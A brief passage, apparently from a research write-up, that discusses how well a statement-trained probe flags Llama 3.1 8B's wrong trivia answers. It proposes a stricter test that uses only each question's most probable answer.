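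The two targets partly overlap. Bao and colleagues' statement-trained probe filtered out about a third of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong trivia answers while rejecting few of the right ones. Those answers were sampled at random, so the model would probably have rejected some of them if asked to check them. A stricter test would use only each question's most probable answer, which the model is most likely to accept.
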